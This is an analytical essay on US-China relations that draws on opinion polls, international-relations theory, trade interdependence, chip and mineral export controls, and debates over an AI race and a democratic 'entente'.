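Dislike of Donald Trump may explain part of the improvement in Americans' views of China. Choi Heon-gyu (2026) of the South Korean news agency Newspim reports that the Chicago Council could not tell whether Americans had come to think better of China or were reacting against Trump's policies and tariffs. In Pew's surveys, the rise in favourable views since 2025 came largely from Democrats, 34 per cent of whom viewed China favourably in March, compared with 18 per cent of Republicans. If the improvement is partisan, it could reverse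 under another president.

Some Americans may need China as an opponent. China Daily (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, quoted Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University as saying that Republicans had made "toughness on China" part of their party's identity and used it to mobilize voters. Polls only partly support this claim. Among Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement, 63 per cent told the Chicago Council that they wanted to limit China's power, but 57 per cent of other Republicans preferred cooperation. Older Republicans were also more likely to call China an enemy in Pew's January survey, with 55 per cent of those aged 50 or over doing so, compared with 32 per cent of younger ones.

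More Americans think that China leads in AI than think their own country does. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* reports a survey of 22–28 June 2026 in which 36 per cent called China more advanced and 12 per cent the United States. Another 18 per cent thought the two were about equal, and 33 per cent were not sure. However, the leading American models have higher index scores than the leading Chinese ones. American opinion of China was softening that summer, not hardening as one would expect if fear of falling behind in AI made people hostile. Most respondents probably do not think of second place in AI as permanent defeat, and those who do might have a different opinion of China.

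### Chinese opinion and the limits of polling

The Chinese public is about as cold towards the United States as Americans are towards China. *Threat and Opportunity* describes a survey of 2,506 Chinese adults that the Carter Center ran with Emory University between 27 October 2025 and 1 January 2026. Respondents rated the United States 34 out of 100, and 73 per cent agreed that it was a threat to China's national security. Of those who agreed, 83 per cent saw a threat over Taiwan and 80 per cent over trade and economics, but only 31 per cent (about 23 per cent of the whole sample) saw one in American political values such as democracy and human rights. The Chinese Communist Party's leaders worry much more about these values. In 2013 an internal directive known as Document No. 9 instructed officials to guard against Western constitutional democracy and "universal values".

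*Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, surveyed people online in July and September 2025 and received 2,000 valid responses. Respondents rated the United States 2.38 out of 5 for favourability, up from 1.85 a year earlier. If the scale starts at 1, that is equivalent to about 34 out of 100, the same as the Carter Center's figure. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* reports that in the Council's poll with the Carter Center, only 17 per cent of Chinese respondents called the United States a friend to China, while 83 per cent said it was not.

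Each public also distrusts the other country's intentions. In the Tsinghua survey, 79 per cent believed that the United States was trying to contain China's development and rise, and 13 per cent that it hoped for healthy competition. Almost eight in ten Americans thought China wanted to be the dominant world leader, according to NPR's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026). These beliefs can reinforce each other. Americans who want to prevent Chinese dominance will support measures that Beijing sees as containment, and Washington sees China's efforts to escape containment as a bid for dominance.

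Neither public sees the other country only as a threat. In the Carter Center's survey, 71 per cent of Chinese respondents thought the two countries had common interests in global security and 68 per cent in technological innovation, the two fields where they compete most dangerously. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026) quotes Nick Zeller, who co-wrote the survey, as saying in March 2026 that the Chinese public believed it was living in a "G2 world" and expected the United States to deal with China on those terms. This means the Chinese public wants equal rank, which is harder for Americans to grant than tolerance.

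Survey figures from China need more caution than American ones. Foreign organizations cannot poll freely in China, because they have to work through licensed Chinese firms and officials can vet the questions. Pew Research Center (2026) compares views of the two powers among 42,151 people interviewed in early 2026, but China is not among the 36 places it lists. The Carter Center surveyed 2,506 people from a Chinese company's panel, using quotas for age, sex and region. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, but people who join such panels differ from those who don't, and quotas correct for only some of the differences. The Center also reported that the share who saw a threat had risen from 61 to 73 per cent in a few months, but the earlier figure came from a pilot with 1,428 respondents.

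Fear can also distort answers. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested this in China with list experiments published in 2024. In such an experiment, people in one random group read several harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. A second group reads the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as support for the Communist Party. If the averages are 1.5 and 2.1, the difference implies that about 60 per cent of people support the Party, without anyone revealing their individual answer. More than 90 per cent of respondents expressed support when asked directly, but the lists implied between 50 and 70 per cent. Criticizing the United States is safe in China, so fear probably distorts answers about that country less. Any distortion it does cause is more likely to hide warmth towards the United States than hostility.

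### Foreigners and their governments

The Tsinghua respondents rated the American government 2.07 out of 5, lower than the country itself. Americans also make some distinction between China and its people. Fifty-eight per cent called China a rival or an adversary in the poll NPR reported, but 53 per cent opposed limiting the number of Chinese students in the United States. Seven in ten Republicans, however, wanted limits. When the Carter Center asked its Chinese respondents how their government should react to American visa restrictions, 40 per cent wanted it to restrict Americans living in China. The other 60 per cent wanted it to keep current policy or encourage more Americans to come.

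The World Values Survey measures attitudes to out-groups more generally by asking people which groups they would not want as neighbours. Its latest completed wave, the seventh, surveyed about 2,600 Americans in 2017 and 3,000 Chinese in 2018. Most people in both countries did not object to immigrants and foreign workers or to people of another race, but the minority who did was larger in China. The Chinese were far more likely than Americans to say that most people can be trusted. Tusicisny found that tolerance of out-groups marked security communities more consistently than trust did, so this trust is less encouraging than it looks. The interviews also predate the pandemic and the release of ChatGPT, and the list of possible neighbours does not mention Americans or Chinese.

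People do not reliably separate their views of a government from how they treat people they associate with it. Reported hate crimes against Asian Americans rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, after Trump began calling COVID-19 the "China virus". The pandemic would probably have caused some of these crimes whatever he had called it.

### How each government describes its own country

American presidents have called their country the leader of the free world since the early Cold War. In this self-image, the Chinese people might one day belong to the free world, but the Communist Party could not. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, argued in July 2020 that if the free world did not change Communist China, China would change the free world. His successor, Antony Blinken, said in 2022 that the United States did not seek to transform China's political system, but Joe Biden often described world politics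 as a contest between democracies and autocracies.

Trump's second administration has gone further than Biden's in accepting other forms of government. Its National Security Strategy of December 2025 renounced imposing democratic change on countries with different traditions. But the administration wants supremacy in AI. Its July 2025 action plan, *Winning the Race*, stated at the outset that the United States was competing for "global dominance" in the technology. The two documents are consistent, since the United States can accept China's government as legitimate and still insist on outranking China.

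China's official self-image rests on what Xi Jinping calls the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation. In this story, foreign powers humiliated China for a century after the First Opium War began in 1839, and the Party is working to restore the country to its proper standing by 2049. The main villains are Britain and Japan, and the United States does not have to be an enemy. But the Party also teaches that rejuvenation requires unification with Taiwan, so the United States becomes an obstacle whenever it helps the island defend itself. AI is also part of the programme, and a 2017 government plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

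Xi's other slogan, the "community with a shared future for mankind", sounds more tolerant because it invites every country, whatever its political system. It has a place for the United States as one power among several, but hardly as the leader of alliances along China's coast. After Pew found in July 2026 that people in 27 of 36 countries and regions preferred China to the United States, *Is it really surprising that a US poll finds China's popularity rising?* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, attributed the result to this vision and to an "equal and orderly" multipolar world. Favourability ratings cannot show why people preferred China, and many respondents may simply have disliked Trump.

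Each country's self-image therefore includes a role for the other, but not one the other wants. American leaders can imagine a prosperous China that comes second in advanced technology, and Chinese leaders can imagine a respected United States that no longer protects Taiwan. Neither vision requires the other country to disappear, which is some improvement on the Cold War. But Americans are used to leading and the Chinese expect to be treated as equals, so neither people has much reason to feel accepted by the other.

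### Whether race language creates the rivalry

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge, warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could itself be dangerous. It might lead governments to start racing, make cooperation look naive and encourage developers to neglect safety. They described how this could happen but did not test it.

*Mainframes* (2020), by Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI, published over seven years, to measure how often they presented it as a competition. The number that did so grew, but their share of all articles about AI fell because other coverage grew faster. The study ended before ChatGPT appeared and left out Chinese-language sources, so it can't show how the two countries talk about AI now. In 2021, Jinghan Zeng argued that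 Beijing had presented AI as a matter of national security partly to mobilize local governments and domestic companies.

Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that American claims about China racing to build superintelligence went beyond the evidence. He thought China's government was more interested in applying AI throughout its economy. If he was right, American companies and officials were partly racing against an opponent they had imagined.

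Constructivists hold that states' ideas about one another shape their interests. Stanley Lim, a Singaporean army officer, applied this view to the United States and China in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. He argued that when the United States repeatedly calls China a "pacing threat" or a rival in its strategies and speeches, it establishes competition as the normal relationship, and officials then find it hard to cooperate even where both sides would gain. He borrowed an example from the political scientist Alexander Wendt, who observed that Americans fear five North Korean nuclear weapons more than five hundred British ones. Lim thought identities change slowly and that changing them would take a policy that outlasted several administrations.

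Pintado Lobato (2015), in *Identidad y alteridad en un mundo en transformación*, suggests why a rivalry may persist even when it is dangerous. She draws on the theory of ontological security, which holds that states want a stable sense of who they are as well as physical safety. An established rival provides that stability because each side knows the rules and its own role. During the Cold War, for example, the Soviet Union and the United States lived under the threat of destruction but were certain of their roles. She also points out that the idea of "the West" has adapted over time, defined in turn against the Soviet Union, jihadist terrorism and China. If American identity works this way, it may need an opponent, but not necessarily China.

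Realists reply that people who call China a rival are describing a fact, because two great powers with no authority above them will compete. John Mearsheimer, a realist whom Lim quotes, thinks the world is "condemned to perpetual great-power competition". On this view, Washington would worry about Chinese AI systems that could find flaws in American power grids even if nobody called China a rival. Realists can also answer Wendt's example by noting that Britain has been an American ally for generations because of conduct and shared enemies as well as words.

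The order of events favours the realists on the origins of the rivalry. China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups in response, twenty years before politicians talked about an AI race. It is less clear whether the language makes the rivalry worse. The Tsinghua survey included a small experiment on this. Before rating the United States, some respondents read positive, neutral or negative news about trade relations, and a control group read nothing. The average ratings out of 100 were:

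| What respondents read | Rating of the United States |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.67 |
| Positive news | 48.05 |
| Neutral news | 49.82 |
| Negative news | 35.27 |

If each group had about 500 people and a standard deviation of 25 points, a difference of more than about three points would be unlikely to arise by chance. Negative news would then have lowered the rating, while positive and neutral news would have raised it by similar amounts. So words can shift opinion, but the experiment was about trade rather than AI and measured the effect only minutes later. Over a longer period, American opinion has not followed the government's language. The share of Americans who called China an enemy fell from 33 per cent in spring 2025 to 28 per cent in January 2026, even though the White House published its plan for winning the AI race between those dates.

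Talk of a race is more likely to do harm among officials, who have to judge whether falling behind would be permanent. If they come to believe it would be permanent because everyone around them says so, they will demand near-certainty about China's restraint before showing any of their own. A speech that drops the word "race" is easy to make, so it would do little to reassure Beijing, but leaders can at least avoid persuading their own officials that only one country can be safe.

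### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the best-known argument for an allied lead in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). Under his proposal, which he called an "entente", a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, building quickly and denying adversaries advanced chips, for example through export controls. The coalition would use this advantage to achieve military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually prefer receiving the benefits to competing against a stronger coalition. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with the democracies permanently ahead.

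Amodei argued that autocrats could use powerful AI to oppress their own people and dominate others, so others had to keep them from getting ahead. The danger is real, and an informal understanding with Beijing would do little to remove it. But his proposal asks China's leaders to accept irreversible military inferiority and trust his proposed coalition not to exploit it. His reference to 1991 will not reassure them, because the Chinese Communist Party studies that year's Soviet collapse as a disaster to avoid.

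The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, attacked the idea within weeks in *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that nobody knew how to control an AI system smarter than people, so a contest to build one was a suicide race that would leave the winner no better off than the loser. He wanted each country to instead adopt safety standards that would stop its own companies from building such systems but still let them develop AI tools that people can control. Each government would do this out of self-interest, since it too would lose power to a system that escaped control.

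The disagreement depends largely on whether the winner could control what it had built. In the earlier model of the security dilemma, mutual restraint is worth 4, racing alone 3, racing together 2 and being left behind −8. Suppose that anyone who races keeps control of the result only with probability c, and otherwise gets −8. Holding back is then better if the chance that the other side holds back is greater than 10c / (12 − c). If control is certain, each side needs to be about 91 per cent sure of the other's restraint. If the chance of control is one in two, 43 per cent is enough, and if it is one in ten, about 8 per cent. So two governments that distrust each other could still hold back if both doubted strongly enough that they could control the technology. Amodei expected careful developers to have a reasonable chance of keeping control, so he had more reason to care who came first.

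By September 2026 Amodei was calling for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the speed of progress and that countries cooperate globally, according to the news agency ANI. These proposals are easier to reconcile with a relationship between equals than the entente was. But they are in tension with the entente, because a coalition that slows down loses part of its lead unless China does too.

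Chinese officials had objected to such coalitions before Amodei proposed his. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI. In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. China would benefit from open access to chips and models, so the principle also suits its interests. But the objection is partly fair, because an entente that admits China only after it has given up competing would make it prove itself first, as the West once did with Eastern Europe, even though China doesn't share Eastern Europe's wish to join.

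### Closer allies and China

America's allies can form a closer community without making one with China less likely. Willy Brandt's West Germany signed treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland in 1970 while it remained a member of NATO, and the alliance's protection made it safer for him to accept borders that many of his voters resented. America's Asian allies could seek better relations with China from a similar position. NATO's relations with Russia show the risk, because Moscow came to believe that the growing community, which it could not join on equal terms, was directed against it. The effect on China depends partly on the allies' purpose. Pooling research on making AI safe costs China nothing and may benefit it, but if the allies define success as keeping China behind, each step towards closer cooperation gives it a reason to catch up by other means.

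Allies may also find it hard to form a united front on a new technology. In *Uncertain Security Community*, Tumkevič compared the United States, Britain, Germany and France on cyber security. She found that they shared values and norms and identified common threats, but had different strategies for dealing with them. In her view, these differences kept a mature cyber-security community from developing. Britain and France, for example, have interpreted international law differently. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that it contained no separate rule against violating another state's sovereignty in cyberspace. France's defence ministry said a year later that breaking into French computer systems could violate French sovereignty.

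At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that France, Germany and China signed. Yet Britain and France do not expect to fight each other, which suggests that a dependable peace can survive disagreement about how to govern a technology, and that the United States and China would not need a common AI policy to have one. Such disagreement also makes an entente harder to organize than Amodei's essay implied.

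## Economic and social conditions for a security community

The trade war between the United States and China challenges the view that commerce and prosperity bring peace. It began in 2018, after goods trade between the two countries had grown more than fivefold since China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

People who link economic life to peace usually make one of four arguments. Karl Deutsch thought societies learn to respond to each other through dense contact. Believers in a "commercial peace" think trade and investment make war too expensive. The political scientist Michael Mousseau thinks how people earn a living inside each country matters more, and whether they depend on contracts with strangers. Ronald Inglehart, who founded the World Values Survey, held that people who grow up secure become more tolerant. These arguments are easy to merge, but a government would act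 differently depending on which one it believed.

### Contact between societies

In Deutsch's account, people learn from each shipment, letter or visit what the other side needs and how it reacts. If the results are good, they seek more contact, and each country acquires officials, traders and teachers who understand the other. But contact also gives countries more to quarrel about. A country that receives a hundred thousand foreign students will have more visa disputes and spying cases than a country that receives none. Deutsch's group therefore thought that governments' ability to respond had to grow at least as fast as the demands on them.

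Psychologists have tested a related idea, that contact between groups makes individuals less prejudiced. In 2006 Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp pooled 515 studies and found that people with more contact with another group were less prejudiced against it. The average correlation was about −0.21, so contact accounted for roughly 4 per cent of the variation in prejudice. Some of that may be because tolerant people seek out contact. In 2019 Elizabeth Levy Paluck and colleagues found only 27 experiments that had assigned contact at random and measured attitudes at least a day later. Contact usually reduced prejudice, though it had less effect on racial and ethnic prejudice. None of the experiments tested racial or ethnic prejudice in adults over 25, who make nearly all foreign policy.

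How hosts treat visitors also matters. Yingjie Fan, Jennifer Pan and colleagues studied Chinese students at American universities around 2020. The students were more favourable to liberal democracy than their peers in China, but those who read racist comments about Chinese people became more supportive of authoritarian rule. Reading non-racist criticism of the Chinese government did not have this effect.

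### Fewer students, more joint papers

The number of Chinese students in the United States has fallen for six years. *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year* (Childs, 2026) reports 254,458 in 2025/26, including about 61,500 graduates on work placements. *中国赴美留学少了一半，全球首次大降温，最新门户开放报告数据惊人* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts the total 31.7 per cent below its peak and the number of undergraduates 49.9 per cent below theirs, which returns undergraduate numbers to their 2012 level. The share of Chinese students studying business has fallen from 29 per cent to under 11 per cent, while the share in mathematics and computing has risen to 23 per cent. The students who still come are therefore more likely to work in fields that Washington considers sensitive.

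The decline began with the pandemic but now has other causes. Among American colleges whose foreign enrolment fell, 88 per cent blamed the visa process and 60 per cent said students were choosing other countries, according to the Hindustan Times' *India remains top source of international students in US, but numbers drop*. These figures cover students of all nationalities.

Few Americans study in China. The number studying there for credit fell from about 11,600 in 2018/19 to fewer than 500 in 2022/23. It has recovered somewhat since, but Childs's list of destinations that attracted record numbers of Americans in 2024/25 includes Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, not China. Today's students will supply the next generation of diplomats and intelligence analysts, so the United States may find Chinese signals harder to understand in the 2040s than it does now.

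Joint AI research has held up better. Stanford University's AI Index found that American and Chinese researchers wrote about four times as many AI papers together in 2021 as in 2010, more than any other pair of countries, though growth slowed to 2 per cent in the final year of that period. The magazine *Wired* examined 5,290 papers accepted by the late-2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that 141 (2.7 per cent) had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0 per cent) a year earlier.

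The table applies Deutsch's test of relative growth, but uses wider totals instead of the traffic inside each country because the totals are easier to find. The trade figures come from the US Census Bureau, which recorded about $582 billion of goods trade with China in 2024 and $415 billion in 2025.

| Link | Change between the two countries | Change in the wider total |
|---|---|---|
| Goods trade, 2024 to 2025 | Down 29% | American goods trade with all countries up about 5% |
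| Chinese students in the United States, 2024/25 to 2025/26 | Down 4.3% | All foreign students down 2.7% |
| Joint papers at NeurIPS, 2024 to 2025 | Up 5% | All accepted papers up 18% |

All three links weakened. Trade fell less than it appears to have, because Chinese parts still reach American shops inside goods assembled in Vietnam or Mexico. But this indirect trade hardly matters for Deutsch's purposes, because Americans learn nothing about China when a Vietnamese factory buys Chinese circuit boards.

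### Trade and the cost of war

The theory that commerce promotes peace depends less on understanding. Norman Angell, a British journalist, argued before the First World War that conquest was no longer profitable because modern wealth consisted of credit and exchange, which an invading army would destroy. In 2001, Erik Gartzke and colleagues argued that economic ties can prevent war by revealing how serious a leader's threats are. When a leader threatens a country in which his own citizens invest, markets fall. If he persists despite the losses, his opponent learns that he is serious, and the two can strike a bargain without fighting.

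Statistical studies disagree about whether trade reduces conflict. John Oneal and Bruce Russett found fewer military disputes between countries whose trade was large relative to their economies. Katherine Barbieri measured dependence differently and found little support for the theory that trade promotes peace. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because firms avoid doing business with a likely enemy. In 2004 Omar Keshk and colleagues allowed for influence in both directions and found that conflict reduced trade, but not that trade reduced conflict. In 2010 Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett took better account of countries' size and distance, and found that trade did reduce conflict. The effect may be real, but it is probably not large, because the finding depends so much on the choice of model.

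The commercial peace argument also depends on the assumption that war would stop trade. Mariya Grinberg showed in 2021 that states often keep trading with an enemy during a war, when the goods take a long time to become militarily useful or when losing the income would hurt them more than continuing the trade. Leaders who expect this will estimate the economic cost of war as lower than the trade figures suggest.

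Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu have defended the theory that trade discourages war against its most famous counterexample, the war of 1914. They point out that the crisis began among states that traded little with each other, such as Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and that alliances then drew in states that traded heavily with each other. This defense makes the theory somewhat less useful for the United States and China, because a war between them would probably also begin with a third party, Taiwan, and an American commitment to it.

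Dale Copeland offered a better explanation of the mixed results in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). He argued that leaders care more about the trade they expect than the trade they have now. Dependence makes them cautious if they expect trade to continue, but if they expect their partner to cut them off, it makes them afraid, and they may fight while they still have supplies. Japan bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States until the Americans froze its assets in July 1941, and it attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

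The economic incentive for peace depends on how long leaders expect trade to last. Suppose trade is worth $100 billion a year to a country whose leaders see a 2 per cent chance each year that the other side will end it for good. On average they expect it to last 50 years, so peace preserves $5 trillion, ignoring interest. If they raise their estimate to 20 per cent, they expect only five more years, worth $500 billion. The economic incentive for peace has then fallen by nine tenths, even though current trade has not fallen.

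### The tariff truce

American and Chinese leaders can't expect much from present agreements. In the spring of 2025 the two countries raised tariffs on each other to 145 and 125 per cent, which the American treasury secretary compared to a near-total trade freeze, according to The Nation Thailand's *US, China prolong tariff truce for 90 days* (2025). They soon backed down, and in October Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea. The Business Times' *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate* reports that each side suspended a 24 per cent tariff and kept a 10 per cent one. In September 2026 they extended the truce only until 10 January 2027, an extension that Einar Tangen, a Beijing-based analyst, called "a temporary sandbag", according to Outlook India's *US-China Trade Truce Extended*.

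The United States may impose new tariffs. The Supreme Court overturned Trump's emergency tariffs in 2026, and on 25 November his trade representative proposed others, arguing that foreign factories produce too much. *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026), by the American law firm Kelley Drye, gives the proposed rate for most Chinese goods as 20 per cent, or 40 if China does not address the complaints. The hearing on the proposal opens two weeks after the truce expires.

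Official contacts are the one link that is clearly growing. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and expected to meet again in December. Their governments have agreed on a $30 billion framework for reducing tariffs and set up a Board of Trade, which first met on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Kupchan, who thinks diplomacy comes before trade, would find this more encouraging than Deutsch would. But Trump said in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem as long as he and Xi were in charge, and an expectation that depends on two leaders staying in power is not dependable in Deutsch's sense.

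### Trade as a weapon

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described in 2019 how governments use economic links against their opponents, which they called weaponized interdependence. Global networks usually run through a few hubs, because buyers and sellers gather where others already are. A government with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch what passes through or to shut an opponent out. In 2012, for example, the Belgian company that carries most banks' payment messages disconnected Iranian banks after the European Union ordered it to and American politicians threatened it with sanctions. The more a country relies on a hub that a rival controls, the less safe it is, so commerce can worsen the security dilemma even though it is expected to ease it.

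The United States has such a hub in advanced chips. American firms design the best AI processors, and factories elsewhere need American software and tools to make them. Since October 2022 Washington has used this position to keep China from getting the most powerful chips and the machines that make them, although it has loosened the rules at times. China has a hub in minerals. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium (a metal used in semiconductors), about 80 per cent of the world's natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to American estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

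Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) traces how Beijing has used export controls on critical minerals. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it answered Trump's tariffs by controlling exports of seven rare earths, and it widened those controls in October. These measures helped make Washington retreat. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, China suspended the mineral ban for a year, and it later extended the suspension by two months, to 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a Chinese researcher who called this a sign of goodwill. But exporters still need licences, and sales to the American military remain banned. Bonnie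 Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America that China had paused some restrictions without giving up the system behind them.

Washington has also kept its restrictions on advanced AI chips as leverage. Days before the Shenzhen summit, it announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using these chips in data centres abroad. China's Commerce Ministry said the rules broke understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures.

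This is deterrence by economic means. Each side holds back because it fears what the other could cut off, and each is trying to protect itself from another embargo. The United States is funding mines and refineries outside China, while China is funding domestic chip factories. If both succeed, neither will be able to hurt the other much by cutting off supplies, and this reason for restraint will disappear.

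Taiwan shows how American export controls can work against peace. Its factories make most of the world's advanced chips, so a war there would damage every large economy. But China would lose less from the destruction of those factories if the controls already prevent it from buying their best chips. China still imports many ordinary chips from Taiwan, so it still has an economic reason to avoid war, but each new control weakens that reason a little. Defenders of the controls can fairly answer that selling China the advanced chips would strengthen its army, which could matter more than preserving that economic reason.

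### Living by contracts with strangers

Mousseau's theory distinguishes two kinds of economy by how people get what they need. In a clientelist economy, they rely on patrons, relatives or the state, who give them jobs and favours in return for loyalty. In a contract-intensive economy, most people buy, sell and work under contracts with strangers, which they trust because courts will enforce them. Mousseau, Orsun and colleagues (2019) argue in *Capitalism and Peace* that living in a contract-intensive economy leads people to want impartial courts and to want strangers to prosper, because a prosperous stranger is a better customer. There is no obvious reason why this interest would not extend to strangers in other countries.

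In a clientelist economy, by contrast, one group's gain is usually another's loss. Rulers have to keep rewarding supporters, and many find it easier to present the whole nation as one group with the state as its patron. Because this kind of nationalism depends on outsiders, rulers can sustain it by quarreling with a foreign country.

The researchers measured contract-intensity by the value of life-insurance contracts per person. This is a useful measure because the customer pays for years, but the insurer pays out only after he has died and can no longer take his business elsewhere. He therefore has to trust the law, rather than the company, to enforce the contract.

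Mousseau and colleagues then took most pairs of countries in each year from 1961 to 2001 and asked whether a crisis began between them in the following year. A crisis meant that at least one government saw a threat to its basic values, limited time to respond and a higher risk of fighting. Each pair was given the score of its less contract-intensive country. Pairs of democracies had fewer crises when the model left out this score. Adding it reduced the coefficient for democracy from −0.10 to −0.05, which was no longer statistically significant. The coefficient for contracts was −0.39 and highly significant. In an ordinary logistic model, that means doubling the insurance figure lowers the odds of a crisis by about 24 per cent. Trade also lost its significance when the score was added. They concluded that contract-intensive economies produce both democracy and peace, and that governments can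 build such economies with public spending and redistribution.

Allan Dafoe disputed this reading of the data. He noted that countries with the highest possible democracy score had also had no fatal disputes with each other, so perfect peace among contract-intensive countries does not prove that contracts caused it. Mousseau and colleagues replied that he had redefined democracy after seeing the results. They also tried a measure that gave extra weight to very democratic countries, and democracy still had no significant effect. Russett thought differences between regimes might account for the finding, but it held when Mousseau's team added those differences to the model.

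The missing data are a bigger worry. Insurance figures existed for only 64 of 157 countries, and the researchers estimated the rest from factors including consumption, investment, energy use, oil exports and whether a country was communist. Their estimates have a correlation of 0.97 with the known figures, but by their own account the countries without figures differ systematically from those with them. For many poor or communist countries, then, the "contracts" variable is partly an index of poverty and communism, which makes it less surprising to find that such countries have more crises. Thorsten Beck and Ian Webb, who compiled the insurance data, also found that income, inflation and banking explained how much life insurance people bought, but the rule of law did not. Mousseau and his co-authors can answer that their result holds after they control for wealth.

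The Cold War further complicates the evidence, because most contract-intensive countries were then American allies with a common enemy. Trump's later tariff threats over Greenland contradict the theory's implication that the leader of one such country cannot want to damage the economy of another. So do the November 2026 proposals to tax goods from the European Union and Japan at 15 per cent. These disputes have caused no deaths, so they do not contradict the theory's narrower claim about fighting.

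### China in Mousseau's theory

Mousseau and colleagues class most fairly wealthy communist countries as clientelist, because officials there distribute income to the loyal. Mousseau (2019) adds in *The End of War* that countries with developed markets are natural allies, and that weaker states tend to side with these countries because they fear stronger neighbours. China is too strong to need such protection, so under the theory it should be among the states most resistant to an American-led order.

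The classification is only partly convincing. Private firms provide most urban jobs in China, and hundreds of millions of people buy from strangers every week. But the Communist Party appoints judges, directs the big banks and can ruin a company that displeases it. China is now the world's second-largest life-insurance market, though Americans still spend far more per person on life insurance.

Online shopping shows why China is hard to classify under Mousseau's theory. He expects people who deal with strangers to demand impartial courts, because private enforcement is expensive. But in the early 2000s, the Chinese internet company Alibaba made private enforcement cheap by holding the buyer's money until the goods arrived, so that strangers would trust each other. Chinese shoppers may therefore have learned to trust strangers without coming to care much about independent judges.

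Singapore is the only lasting case of a contract-intensive country that the researchers do not count as a democracy. It shows that China could in principle have such an economy under one-party rule, but one city-state is weak evidence. China's recent history also fits Mousseau's theory poorly, since its economy depended far more on contracts in 2020 than in 1980, yet its relations with the United States were far worse. The two countries shared a Soviet enemy in 1980, and China may not yet be contract-intensive enough, but that kind of defence could explain away almost any result.

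If he is right all the same, American policy has pursued the wrong goal, because selling China more soybeans would do little for peace. An economy in which an ordinary Chinese person could sue a state bank and win would help, but Washington can hardly create one from outside.

### Growing up secure

Inglehart argued that for most of history people lived close to starvation, and that when land could feed only one tribe, fear of another was realistic. In his account, people who grow up taking survival for granted are freer to be curious about strangers and new ideas. When survival becomes uncertain, they unite behind strong leaders and turn against outsiders.

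His best evidence came from comparing generations. In surveys of six West European countries in the early 1970s, among people over 65, those who put economic and physical safety first outnumbered those who put self-expression first by more than ten to one. Among people born after the Second World War, the two groups were about equal. Over the next 35 years these generations mostly kept their priorities as they aged, which suggests the difference was not just youthful idealism. But education also rose over those decades, and it is hard to say how much of the change was due to schooling rather than material security.

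By this reasoning, Chinese people born after 1980 should be less hostile to foreigners than their parents, who remember hunger. Alastair Iain Johnston's study of surveys in Beijing from 1998 to 2015 gives this some support, since younger residents were less nationalistic than older ones. However, Beijing is richer than most of China, and the surveys ended before the trade war.

Economic insecurity seems to change political attitudes faster than economic security does. Economists estimate that competition from Chinese imports eliminated two million or more American jobs between 1999 and 2011, many of them in small manufacturing towns. David Autor and colleagues found that the congressional districts hit hardest became more politically extreme, and that the mainly white ones moved towards conservative Republicans. In Britain, Cameron Ballard-Rosa and colleagues found that people in areas more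 exposed to Chinese imports held more authoritarian values. So the trade that was supposed to deter war also helped to create voters who distrusted foreigners, at least where new jobs didn't replace the lost ones. This partly explains why US-Chinese relations worsened while trade boomed, although Chinese missiles and American alliances also affected relations.

### AI, jobs and tolerance

AI could hurt office workers as imports hurt factory towns, but the measured effects so far are modest and disputed. Using American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in August 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs. They reported a larger gap in later versions of their paper. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied about 25,000 workers in occupations where AI chatbots were common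 and found almost no effect on pay or hours through 2024. The results may differ because AI is affecting young Americans looking for a first job but not established Danish workers.

Evidence on whether such losses reduce tolerance comes from earlier automation. Massimo Anelli and colleagues found that Western Europeans more exposed to industrial robots were more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Nicole Wu found that American workers at higher risk from automation were more likely to oppose free trade and immigration, which suggests that people blame foreigners for the effects of automation. If the pattern holds for AI, an American accountant who loses her job to an American AI system may still resent China. But robots mostly replaced factory workers, and graduates may react differently.

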